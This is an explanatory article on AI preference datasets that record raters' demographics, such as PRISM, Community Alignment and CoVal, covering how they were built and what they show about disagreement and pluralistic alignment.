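# Preference datasets that record who the raters are, and what they can show about aligning AI with many people

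## What are these datasets meant to find out?

A preference dataset contains prompts, language models' responses to them, and people's ratings of those responses or choices among them. Developers use these datasets to train and evaluate language models. Most record little or nothing about the raters, the people who made the judgements. A few record each rater's country, age, gender, ethnicity and religion, and sometimes politics. These characteristics, linked to each of the rater's judgements, are called demographic annotation. The best known of these datasets is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built with 1,500 people from 75 countries and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Meta's Community Alignment (2025) and OpenAI's CA-1 (2025) and CoVal (2026) came later.

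People disagree about what makes a good answer, especially on moral, religious and political questions. A developer who trains one model for everybody has to settle those disagreements. Demographic data about the raters lets researchers check how the developer settled them and whose judgements were overruled.

### How human ratings train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three phases. First, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Second, they have the model produce two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Third, they adjust the language model so that its responses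 score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those the raters saw.

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

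Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each response gets an implied score based on how much more probable the tuned model makes it than the starting model did. Developers put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula to train the model.

As of 2026, developers also train models on rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether a proof or program is correct. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that human ratings may matter less over time, but point out that they remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Answers in these areas involve values, and a computer cannot check them.

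In their standard form, RLHF and DPO both give each response one score for the whole population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors in measuring a truth they share. This is harmless for many tasks. Nearly everyone prefers a summary that gets the facts right, for example. But researchers also make this assumption where it isn't justified. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, criticises a prevailing practice of treating disagreement as noise and removing it by majority vote or a statistical equivalent.

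### What disappears when ratings carry no names

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to move an ageing mother into a care home. Response A says no, as long as the care is good. Response B says children should keep a parent at home if they possibly can. A hundred raters, sixty in country X and forty in country Y, compare the two responses. Sixty of the hundred choose A.

At least four quite different populations would produce that result. The figures below are expected averages, and a real sample would vary around them.

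| What the raters are like | Choose A, all 100 | Choose A, 60 in X | Choose A, 40 in Y | Switch when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: each picks A with probability 0.6 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 48% |
| Split by country: X always picks A, Y always B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Split by a trait that nobody recorded | 60 | 36 | 24 | 0% |
| Indifference: 20 prefer A, 80 toss a coin | 60 | 36 | 24 | 40% |

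An anonymous dataset with one judgement per rater contains only the column for all 100. A reward model fitted to it gives A the same lead of about 0.4 points in every row.

How often the tuned model answers A depends on how hard the developer tunes. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the tuned model answers A 60% of the time with a penalty of weight 1, and 98% of the time with a penalty of weight 0.1. In the noise row, this shift toward A is a mild improvement for everybody. In the second row, a model that answers A 98% of the time almost always gives people in Y the answer they reject, and the developer couldn't tell this from the pooled data.

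Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. Anonymous forced choices reveal only the average lean towards A. The amount of lasting disagreement and the share of raters with no preference could lie anywhere in a wide range. They also show that this range can be narrowed by asking the same rater twice and comparing how often raters contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. In the table, two different raters disagree 48% of the time in every row. Subtracting the rate at which raters contradict themselves, in the last column, leaves zero for noise, 48 points for either split, and 8 points for indifference. A "no preference" button then shows directly which raters are indifferent.

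The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Noisy answers can be averaged. A lasting split between raters calls for personalisation, or at least an open decision about whose preferences the model won't follow. Indifference calls for a better question. The proof assumes that, given a rater's settled leanings, their second answer is independent of their first. But raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, in which case noise will look like a settled preference.

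Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) similarly show, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to learn the average score across different types of user, but that knowing two judgements came from the same person allows a better approximation. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole mix of rater types, under some conditions on how preferences are structured. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result, that pairwise choices never suffice and raters must rank three or more responses. These results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions, but they leave it unclear how much a dataset designer needs to collect from each rater.

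An identification number for each rater can therefore show that raters hold firm, differing views. Demographic annotation can show which groups disagree, but only if the dataset records the characteristic that divides them. In the third row of the table, for example, the country columns look exactly like noise although every rater has a firm view. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term hidden context for whatever shaped a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's religion, or anything else the designers did not think to ask about, is hidden context until the dataset has a column for it.

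Real data contain some of each. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for cases where one rater had scored nearly the same exchange more than once. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a stock greeting 10, then 50, then 100. The wording was identical in 44 of the inconsistent cases, and the researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of those. That proportion can't be generalized to PRISM as a whole, because the 44 cases were selected for having inconsistent scores. In the other 80% of pairs, the scores differed by less than 15 points, so I don't think the result shows that ratings are mostly noise.

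### What a model could be aligned to

Once a dataset shows who disagrees with whom, someone has to choose an alignment target, which is whatever a model is meant to match. The target could be the average preference, the preference of the worst-off group, a set of stated principles, or each user's own preference.

In the care-home example, if the hundred raters give scores out of 100 instead of choosing, each of these targets can lead to a different decision. Suppose raters in X give A 90 and B 55, and raters in Y give A 20 and B 65. The average over all the raters is 62 for A and 59 for B, so a developer who aims for the highest average picks A. A developer who prioritizes the worse-off group picks B, because B's lowest group score is 55 and A's is 20. A developer who serves each user separately gives A to people in X and B to people in Y. If most raters had written beforehand that an assistant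 should not tell families what to do, a developer who follows stated principles would use neither.

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it, and most later work uses the same terms.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. (The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) To the care-home question it might reply, "Many families see good professional care as a way of looking after a parent. Others believe that children owe their parents a place at home, and still others would leave the decision to your mother." Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a careless choice gives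 a fringe view the same prominence as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. Developers can also train a model directly to answer this way. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does so with a single small model, whereas an earlier system merged the outputs of several community-specific models.

A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified perspective. Asked to reason from a strong duty to one's parents, it might reply, "Your mother should stay with you if at all possible, so look first for help that you can bring into the house." *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a case of this, where the perspective is one user's values. Developers must decide which perspectives to rule out. They also risk caricature, since a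 model told to answer like a person from a particular place can ignore the differences among people there.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of a country's adults think the move acceptable, then out of a hundred one-line verdicts from the model, about seventy will be "It is acceptable" and about thirty will be "It is wrong." This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but much less useful to a single worried user, who receives only one verdict, drawn at random.

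Sorensen and colleagues also suspected that ordinary tuning damages this last form, and tested this on multiple-choice opinion questions. They measured the distance between a model's spread of answers and that of people in a given country, with zero for a perfect match. For Google's Gemma 7B and American respondents, the distance was 0.36 before tuning and 0.52 after. The distance also grew in nearly every other comparison; the exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. The models are old by now and the questions were short with fixed options, so the result supports the suspicion but doesn't show that feedback training always has this effect.

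### What makes a dataset a testbed

A dataset becomes a testbed when researchers use it to compare rival methods. They set aside some of the ratings, fit each method on the rest, and see which one best predicts or satisfies the ratings they set aside. Because the people and prompts are the same for every method, a difference in the results comes from the method.

In the jury-pluralistic benchmark that Sorensen and colleagues propose, each rater is a juror with their own scoring function. The researcher must declare a welfare function, which combines the jurors' scores into one number. The researcher can then replace the average with the lowest score, for example, and rerun the benchmark with the same jury. A pooled reward model already has one way of combining raters' preferences built in.

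Researchers can hold back some of each rater's judgements to test whether a method has learned that person's preferences, or hold back whole raters to test whether it works for new people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) holds back whole raters, using three quarters of them for training and the rest for testing. Its 60 raters are simulated, with three conflicting groups among them, and they supply 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. Because the raters are simulated, the researchers know the true groups and can check a method against them. With real people, they can check it only against more of those people's judgements. Halpern and colleagues note that a preference model must also generalize to new prompts and new responses.

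A newly tuned model writes answers that no rater in the dataset saw, so researchers have to estimate what each rater would have thought of them. PRISM has roughly 46 scored responses per person, which is little evidence about someone's values. Grouping raters by nationality or another recorded trait provides more data for each estimate, but it assumes that members of a group agree. Sorensen and colleagues accept estimated judgments for training, but would ideally have human raters confirm the evaluation.

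Researchers can use these datasets to study several long-running arguments about values quantitatively. Kirk and colleagues framed PRISM around how to collect feedback, on which topics, from whom and to what end. In their case studies, they ask whether different people start different conversations, whether they favour different models, and how the choice of raters affects the welfare of everyone else. Researchers can also compare what a rater says in a survey that a model should be like (a stated preference) with how the same person rates actual responses (a contextual preference). For any proposed alignment target, they can estimate how well each group fares and how much one group gives up when another gains.

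## How were PRISM and the later datasets built, and what do they record?

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Each participant filled in a survey and then held live conversations with language models. The two stages took 70 minutes on average, and participants earned £9 an hour.

### One participant's path through PRISM

Participants gave their consent, read a short explanation of what a language model is, and answered questions about how often they used one and what for. Most (84%) had used a language model, either in a chat window or inside another product.

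She then writes what Kirk and colleagues call a constitution, a few sentences telling an imagined AI model how it should always behave and what it should never do. A developer could use it as a system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a user's first message.

Next she gives her stated preferences by moving sliders between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree". Each slider has a statement beside it, for example that it is important for a model to produce factual and informative responses. The statements cover factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, diversity, personalisation and fit with her own values. The software stores each position as a number from 0 to 100 but doesn't show it to her, so that she won't fix on a number and repeat it.

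She also describes her values and guiding principles in her own words. The survey ends with questions about her age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, command of English, country of birth and country of residence. She can decline to answer any of these questions, and none of them is about politics.

In the second stage, the participant is asked to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. In an unguided conversation, she can raise any topic. In a values-guided one, she brings up something important to her, such as work, family or religion. In a controversy-guided one, she picks a subject on which people in her community or country disagree. She chooses the type of each conversation, then writes the opening prompt.

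Suppose a participant asks whether it is wrong to move her mother into a care home. Up to four models answer, from a pool of 21, of which 12 were commercial and nine were openly available. Kirk and colleagues instructed every model to keep to 50 words, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings and participants wouldn't tire of reading. Most models exceeded the limit, and the average response was 89 words. If a model failed or took longer than 30 seconds, the participant saw fewer than four responses.

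She scores each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stores as a number from 1 to 100 that she doesn't see. Nobody tells her what a good response looks like. Kirk and colleagues chose scores because they show how strongly someone prefers one response to another, and because researchers can turn scores into a ranking but not the reverse. If she gives the four responses 90, 85, 30 and 10, her scores show that she rates the first two about equally and far above the others. But one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50. Kirk and colleagues write that, in hindsight, it might have been smarter to make participants rank the responses, or to collect both ratings and rankings.

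The model with the highest score then continues the conversation, and the software breaks ties at random. Each of her later messages gets two responses from that model, which differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. These responses are more alike than responses from different models, and participants scored them closer together. She has to continue for at least one more turn. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten turns, and the average was 3.4.

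After each conversation she rates the winning model on most of the qualities from the survey, and then rates how much each one mattered in her choice of that model. Finally she writes a comment on what was good, bad and missing in the conversation as a whole. These comments average 29 words.

PRISM has 8,011 conversations, with 27,172 messages from participants and 68,371 scored responses. Of the 1,500 people who took the survey, 104 did not go on to have conversations. On average, the other 1,396 each had 5.7 conversations and scored 49 responses. Some had uneven numbers of each conversation type because they lost count or had technical trouble, so Kirk and colleagues also released a balanced subset of 1,246 people with equal numbers of each type. A pseudonymous identifier links every score to the rater's survey answers.

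One weakness of the procedure is that a participant's highest score also decides which model she talks to next. Someone who finds an offensive model more entertaining than a good one has a reason to score the offensive one higher, and Kirk and colleagues can't rule out that some participants did this.

### Who took part in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They looked for fluent English speakers who lived in the country where they were born, so that expatriates wouldn't represent the countries they had moved to.

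Prolific could supply samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and it required at least 300 people per sample. For other countries, Kirk and colleagues set up 33 separate studies, capped the number of places in each, and balanced men and women where they could. Without the caps, a few countries would have filled most of the places. Portugal, Germany and Poland together had 46% of the eligible workers in Europe, and all 6,584 eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa.

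The participants were born in 75 countries, but almost half of them, 726 people, lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Twenty-three of the countries of birth, including Brazil, have only one participant each. Nine participants were born in India and four in China. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa. Of the 50 born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel, so PRISM's results for the Middle East mostly describe people born in Israel.

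Some religious groups in PRISM are also small. About half the participants described themselves as non-religious and a third as Christian, while 31 were Muslim and five were Hindu. About 65% were white, 59% had a university degree, and half were under 35. PRISM has enough people to compare men with women, or Americans with Britons, but not Hindus with Muslims.

Even so, it was a large improvement on earlier practice. Kirk and colleagues note that in an early feedback dataset from the AI company Anthropic, 28 people, all living in the United States, contributed more than 80% of the feedback.

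Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, since no fixed list suits people everywhere. This produced 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. Kirk and colleagues first used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to sort these into groups, but it classed people who wrote "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked the labels by hand. They counted anyone who mentioned a religion as a member of it, so a participant who wrote that he was Jewish but didn't believe in God would appear as Jewish. The public data includes the original descriptions, so other researchers can make that distinction if they need to.

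### Putting several raters on the same prompt

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their conversations resemble ordinary use, but each prompt usually has only one rater. If the participant in Chile gives an answer about care homes 40 points and a student in Leeds gives an answer about immigration 80, the gap could come from the people, the questions or the models. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for prompts that several participants happened to share, though these clusters are small. In one, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

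An earlier dataset, DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), had already solved this problem for judgements of safety. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues published it in 2023. Many raters judge whether the same conversation is safe, and the data include the raters' demographics. Researchers can use DICES to study whether men and women agree that an exchange is harmful, but not which of two harmless answers they would prefer.

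Meta's Community Alignment dataset extends the idea to general preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons. In each comparison, the rater picked the best of four responses. In the opening turn, a model wrote three of the responses together so that they would express different values, and the fourth was its default answer. In later turns, it wrote all four together. Raters began with prompts from a fixed list and later wrote their own opening prompts. Conversations ran for two to four turns, and the rater wrote every message after the first. At least ten people rated responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

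Zhang and colleagues prepared 1,146 fixed prompts in English and had professionals translate them, so the figure of 2,582 presumably counts each language version separately. If so, the ten or more people who judged the same text mostly come from one country. Researchers could then study disagreement within Italy directly, but they would have to match up translations of the same prompt to compare Italy with Brazil.

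The fixed prompts also leave out most of the subjects on which people are known to clash. Zhang and colleagues had a language model draft them, and told it to avoid politics, human rights, hate speech, misinformation, and physical and mental health, among other topics. Most of the prompts ask for everyday help with writing, recommendations, travel plans, or career advice, or ask about the AI itself. Zhang and colleagues chose these uses because people's preferences had varied most on them in an earlier survey. The prompts that several people rated in Community Alignment are therefore mostly everyday requests. PRISM includes conversations about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, but only one person rated each conversation.

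OpenAI's data cover contested subjects, and several people rated the same prompts. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports on a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how it intends the models to behave. Both CA-1 and CoVal come from this work. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports a sample of about 1,000 people from 19 countries, each of whom saw up to 20 prompts.

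OpenAI derived these synthetic prompts from principles in the Model Spec that people could reasonably dispute, such as being empathetic, staying objective, or presenting views from across a spectrum of opinion. They include questions about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, what economic advantages polygyny has in rural Senegal, and how a manager can avoid hiring women without being sued. After Hitzig and colleagues removed unusable material, 986 prompts remained, with about 17 participants each. Because the prompts came from the Model Spec, the data are unlikely to reveal disputes that it doesn't touch on.

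Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, narrowed the subject much further, to gender. They wanted raters from different groups to judge the same material, so that differences in ratings wouldn't simply reflect differences in topic. They took prompts on this subject from existing tests of safety and bias, and generated the responses with a small model that had no safety filtering, so that raters would see some plainly bad answers. They selected 1,761 of 37,884 exchanges and recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five. Each exchange had an average of 3.1 raters, which is enough to show that people disagree about an exchange but far too few to compare how different groups rated it.

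Ten raters don't go very far either. If $n$ people from each of two groups choose between two responses, and a share $p$ of each group prefers the first, the gap between the observed shares has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With five men and five women, drawn from groups whose opinions are evenly split, the standard error of the gap between them is 32 percentage points. The men could favour a response by 60 points more than the women by chance alone. Measuring the gap to within ten points either way, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about 190 people in each group. None of these datasets has that many raters on a single prompt, so researchers have to pool results over many prompts to compare groups. Pooling can make a group that differs strongly on a few subjects and agrees on the rest look much like everybody else.

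By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey covers only 60 prompts but measures very precisely how a population divides over them. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries, matched to each national population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. Each person saw 20 of the prompts, which gives 5,000 choices per prompt. For each prompt, people chose among four responses. The researchers had selected three by hand to represent known differences in values, and the fourth was a model's default answer. The survey is separate from the Community Alignment dataset, although both come from the same paper and cover the same countries.

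### Reaching people outside the English-speaking world

About 99% of the text in PRISM is in English, and Kirk and colleagues say that cultural diversity is hard to measure without linguistic diversity. Community Alignment addresses this limitation most directly, with about 66% of its comparisons in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Outside India, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the raters were native speakers of their country's language. In India, each rater worked in Hindi or English, whichever they knew better.

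All these raters also had to know some English. The instructions were in English, and so were the written explanations, because the company that hired the raters needed to check the quality of what they wrote. A person in Brazil who speaks only Portuguese couldn't take part, even where the conversations were in Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the requirement made it harder to find people with less education.

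They tried to match the age, gender, education and ethnicity of people who use generative AI in each country, but failed. The hiring company could invite the right mix of people but couldn't make them finish the work. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by live video call, which delayed many of their annotations or left them incomplete. These problems arose even though the pay, at $28 to $90 an hour, was several times what PRISM's participants earned.

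Zhang and colleagues ran a first round in April and May 2025, then a second in September and October to recruit the groups they had missed. They then selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people across five countries. By their count, the comparable part of PRISM has 473 people in two countries. In each of the five countries, the subset's shares by age, gender and ethnicity are within five percentage points of the target, or within ten for people over 55 in France and Italy. They couldn't balance education, and roughly three-quarters of the American and Indian raters in the subset had finished a post-secondary course. They warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

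Ali and colleagues translated their English exchanges into German with DeepL, a machine translation service, and had a native German speaker check that the meaning was preserved. This kept the material the same for both countries, but the German participants were judging answers to questions first written in English to test English-language models.

### Scores, choices, rankings and reasons

The datasets also differ in how much information each judgement provides. Picking the best of four responses shows the rater's preference in three of the six possible pairs, because the winner beats each of the others. Ranking all four shows it in all six. Scoring them does the same and also shows how far apart the rater considers the responses, if the rater uses the slider carefully.

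The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 choices, which establish a preference in 201 pairs of responses. The median participant in PRISM rated responses in 19 turns over six conversations. Six of those turns had four responses and thirteen had two, so the ratings establish a preference in about 49 pairs, or fewer if some scores were equal. A participant in OpenAI's study who ranked the responses to 20 prompts established a preference in 120 pairs. These totals slightly overstate the information in rankings, because placing A above B and B above C already implies that A is above C. The comparison still shows why Zhang and colleagues recommend Community Alignment for work on personalisation. They also provide a balanced subset of 1,850 people who completed at least ten conversations.

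Ali and colleagues had participants rate one response at a time, without asking which response they preferred. Participants rated each response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Each of the 1,095 participants rated five responses on all five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. They read a definition of each quality before starting, whereas PRISM's participants decided for themselves what made a response good. Definitions make it more likely that raters are judging the same thing. But if two groups differ in what they call toxic, a definition may remove some of the disagreement that the researchers hoped to measure.

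These numbers don't show why a rater preferred a response. In PRISM, raters gave written comments at the end of each conversation. In Community Alignment, raters explained 44% of their individual choices. One rater, for instance, preferred a response for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. Zhang and colleagues argue that reasons tied to a single comparison will be easier to use in training than remarks about a whole conversation.

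Hitzig and colleagues focused on the reasons for participants' preferences. After ranking four responses, each participant saw six criteria that a response to that prompt might meet, and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating means the model should meet the criterion, a negative rating means it should avoid doing so, and the size of the number shows how much the participant cares. Participants could also add their own criteria. Nobody else saw these additions, so each has only one person's rating, and we can't tell whether it was an eccentric wish or something most participants would have endorsed.

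About 15,000 criteria remained after cleaning, roughly 15 per prompt. CoVal-full keeps all of them, including those that conflict. For the question about polygyny, one criterion is that the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should give the Islamic context that explains the practice. CoVal-core keeps at most four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants. CoVal-full is therefore the better starting point for studying disagreement.

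### Which traits the researchers recorded

PRISM records raters' religion but not their political orientation. Community Alignment records political orientation, age, gender, ethnicity and education, but its published breakdowns don't include religion. Ali and colleagues recorded gender, age, ethnicity, political orientation and country. Because none of the three reports both religion and political orientation, they can't be used to tell whether a disagreement over euthanasia follows religious or political lines.

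Datasets that record the same trait may use different categories for it, and the categories can also differ between countries within one dataset. France and Italy have little or no official data on ethnicity, so for Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues recorded whether raters in France were immigrants and whether raters in Italy were foreign nationals. They distinguished Indo-Aryan from Dravidian raters in India and used the usual American categories in the United States. Because "ethnicity" means something different in each country, a finding that it matters more in one than in another would be hard to interpret.

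Political labels have gaps too. In Italy, 31% of raters said they didn't think of themselves in terms of left and right, 18% preferred not to answer, and 15% placed themselves in the centre. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning Italians therefore leaves out nearly two-thirds of the sample, whose views may well differ from those of both groups.

Researchers could use PRISM's self-written descriptions to group participants by what they say they care about, or by the principles in their constitutions, instead of by fixed categories. They could then check whether these groups predict ratings better than age or country does. Kirk and colleagues suggest this as future work because demographic traits are only a rough guide to what a person values.

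### What each design can answer

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | CA-1 and CoVal | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | about 1,000 | 1,095 |
| Countries | 75 by birth, 38 by residence | 5 | 19 | 2 |
| Languages | 99% English | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | English in the published examples | English, German |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | about 17 | 3.1 on average |
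| Judgements per person | 49 scored responses on average | 67 choices (median) | up to 20 rankings, plus ratings of criteria | 25 ratings of 5 responses |
| Scale | hidden score, 1 to 100 | best of four | ranking of four; criteria from −10 to 10 | five-point agreement on five qualities |
| Who wrote the prompts | participants | a language model, then raters | a language model, from the Model Spec | authors of earlier benchmarks |

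Researchers can study whether different people ask a language model different questions only if participants choose their own subjects. PRISM is the best source for this because a third of its conversations were meant to be unguided. Raters in Community Alignment also wrote prompts, but their instructions asked them to raise something connected with their values. The other two designs can't be used to study this because their participants wrote no prompts.

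To study whether people disagree about the same answer, researchers can use Community Alignment for everyday requests, CoVal for contested ones, and DICES for safety. These datasets also suit work on rules for combining judgements, because such rules need several people's views of the same options. With PRISM, researchers instead have to treat the models as the options and estimate how much a person would like a model they may not have rated. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models.

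Among the datasets in the table, only PRISM asks people what they want from a model in general and then records how they rate its answers, so it is well suited to comparing stated preferences with contextual ones. CoVal comes close, but its participants rated criteria for one prompt at a time, after they had seen the responses, so their criteria may partly describe those responses.

None of these projects planned to have the same person make the same comparison twice, which is the most direct way to separate firm preferences from noise. For a follow-up to OpenAI's study, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants and gave them prompts they had already seen. But each participant ranked one original response against two newly rewritten ones, so the follow-up tests how well the criteria predict new rankings and can't show whether participants would have repeated their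 old ones.

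## How much do preferences differ between groups, and how much within them?

Differences between group averages are mostly small, and people in the same group disagree with one another far more than the averages differ. A rater's age, gender or country therefore poorly predicts how they will judge a particular answer. Group differences can still matter a great deal when a minority objects strongly to a few kinds of answer.

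### What different people ask about

In their first case study with PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people start different conversations. They used a language model to turn each opening prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped prompts with similar numbers. This put 70% of the prompts into 22 topics, such as abortion, climate change and travel. For each topic, they ran a regression to estimate how much a participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion each change the chance of choosing that topic when the others stay the same. The regression also accounted for the type of conversation, because people asked to raise a controversial subject are more likely to mention abortion whatever their background.

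For these characteristics, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance, so background does affect what people ask about. Women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Black participants asked less about climate change than white ones. Americans asked more about abortion than participants from any other region. A significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. Some of the other 89% may also be real differences that went undetected because the groups had too few members.

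The instructions affected what participants talked about more consistently than their backgrounds did. Conversation type was significantly related to every topic except climate change. Participants told to raise a controversy often chose gender, abortion or the Israel–Palestine conflict. Those told to talk about their values often chose relationships, job searches or religion, and those with a free choice tended towards popular culture, recipes and travel.

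Kirk and colleagues also looked at small clusters of very similar prompts. In 84% of these clusters, the participants' backgrounds were at least as mixed as in a random draw from the sample, so people from different groups ask many of the same questions. They still disagreed about responses to nearly identical prompts, which means their disagreement doesn't come only from asking about different things. But the clusters are too small to compare groups. The cluster about whether God exists has seven people on each side. If the standard deviation within each group were 25 points, the gap between the two averages would have a standard error of 13 points.

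### Which models people prefer

In a second case study, Kirk and colleagues asked whether people from different backgrounds prefer different models. They used the opening turns of the 6,669 conversations in PRISM's balanced subset. When a participant scored two models' responses to the same prompt, the model with the higher score won. Scores within five points counted as a tie.

These contests are turned into a ranking using an imaginary counter that moves from model to model. The counter is more likely to move to models that often beat the one it is on. A model's score is the long-run share of time the counter spends on it, so a model gains more from beating strong rivals than weak ones.

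The ranking changed depending on which participants were included. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, Meta's llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and Mistral's mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. The ranking also changed with the subject. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while the opposite was true of Anthropic's claude-2.

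It is hard to know how much of this reflects the preferences of particular groups. Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models using random samples of 100 participants, and repeated this a thousand times. The scores varied so much that the top ten models were hard to tell apart. PRISM has only 118 participants born in Africa, so a ranking for Africa is about as noisy as one from these random samples. The reported shifts are also each model's largest rise or fall in any group, and the largest of many noisy changes will look large even if all the groups have the same preferences.

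A change in rank can also exaggerate a small change in score. If seven models have almost equal scores, a tiny improvement can move an eighth model above all of them. The results are good evidence that a ranking depends on who takes part, but weak evidence that people in Africa particularly like mistral-7b.

The PRISM ranking also differs from that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, largely on practical and coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on the website, and zephyr-7b did significantly better. The people, topics and incentives all differ, so this comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

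Some influences on ratings are common to most participants. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 responses from PRISM by comparing the scores that each person gave to different responses to the same prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher. The same increase in the language of refusals and disclaimers, such as a model's reminder that it has no opinions, was associated with a score 2.1 points lower. In conversations about controversial subjects, length raised scores more and refusal language lowered them less. A difference between two groups' favourite models could therefore come partly from what each group chose to discuss.

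### How groups judge the same response

Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone material on the same subject, gender. They varied the attitudes in the responses by instructing their model to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. They estimated the effects of country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together in a mixed model, a regression that also allows for some participants being consistently harsher than others. For this analysis, they reduced the five-point scale to agree, neutral and disagree. They compared every other group with a reference group of white, liberal American women aged 18 to 30.

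The study reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), from an odds ratio of 0.82 for men. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, her odds are 1. An otherwise similar man's odds are 0.82, which is a 45% chance, five percentage points lower. The other percentages in the study need the same conversion.

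| Quality | Who is compared | Reported difference | Odds ratio | If 50% of the reference group agree, share of the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | men with women | 18% less | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypically biased | men with women | 20.9% less | 0.79 | 44% |
| Sensitive and open | conservatives with liberals | 27.9% more | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitive and open | Black with white raters | 58% more | 1.58 | 61% |
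| Emotionally aware | conservatives with liberals | 27% more | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotionally aware | Black with white raters | 44% more | 1.44 | 59% |
| Helpful | ages 51–60 with 18–30 | 40.6% less | 0.59 | 37% |
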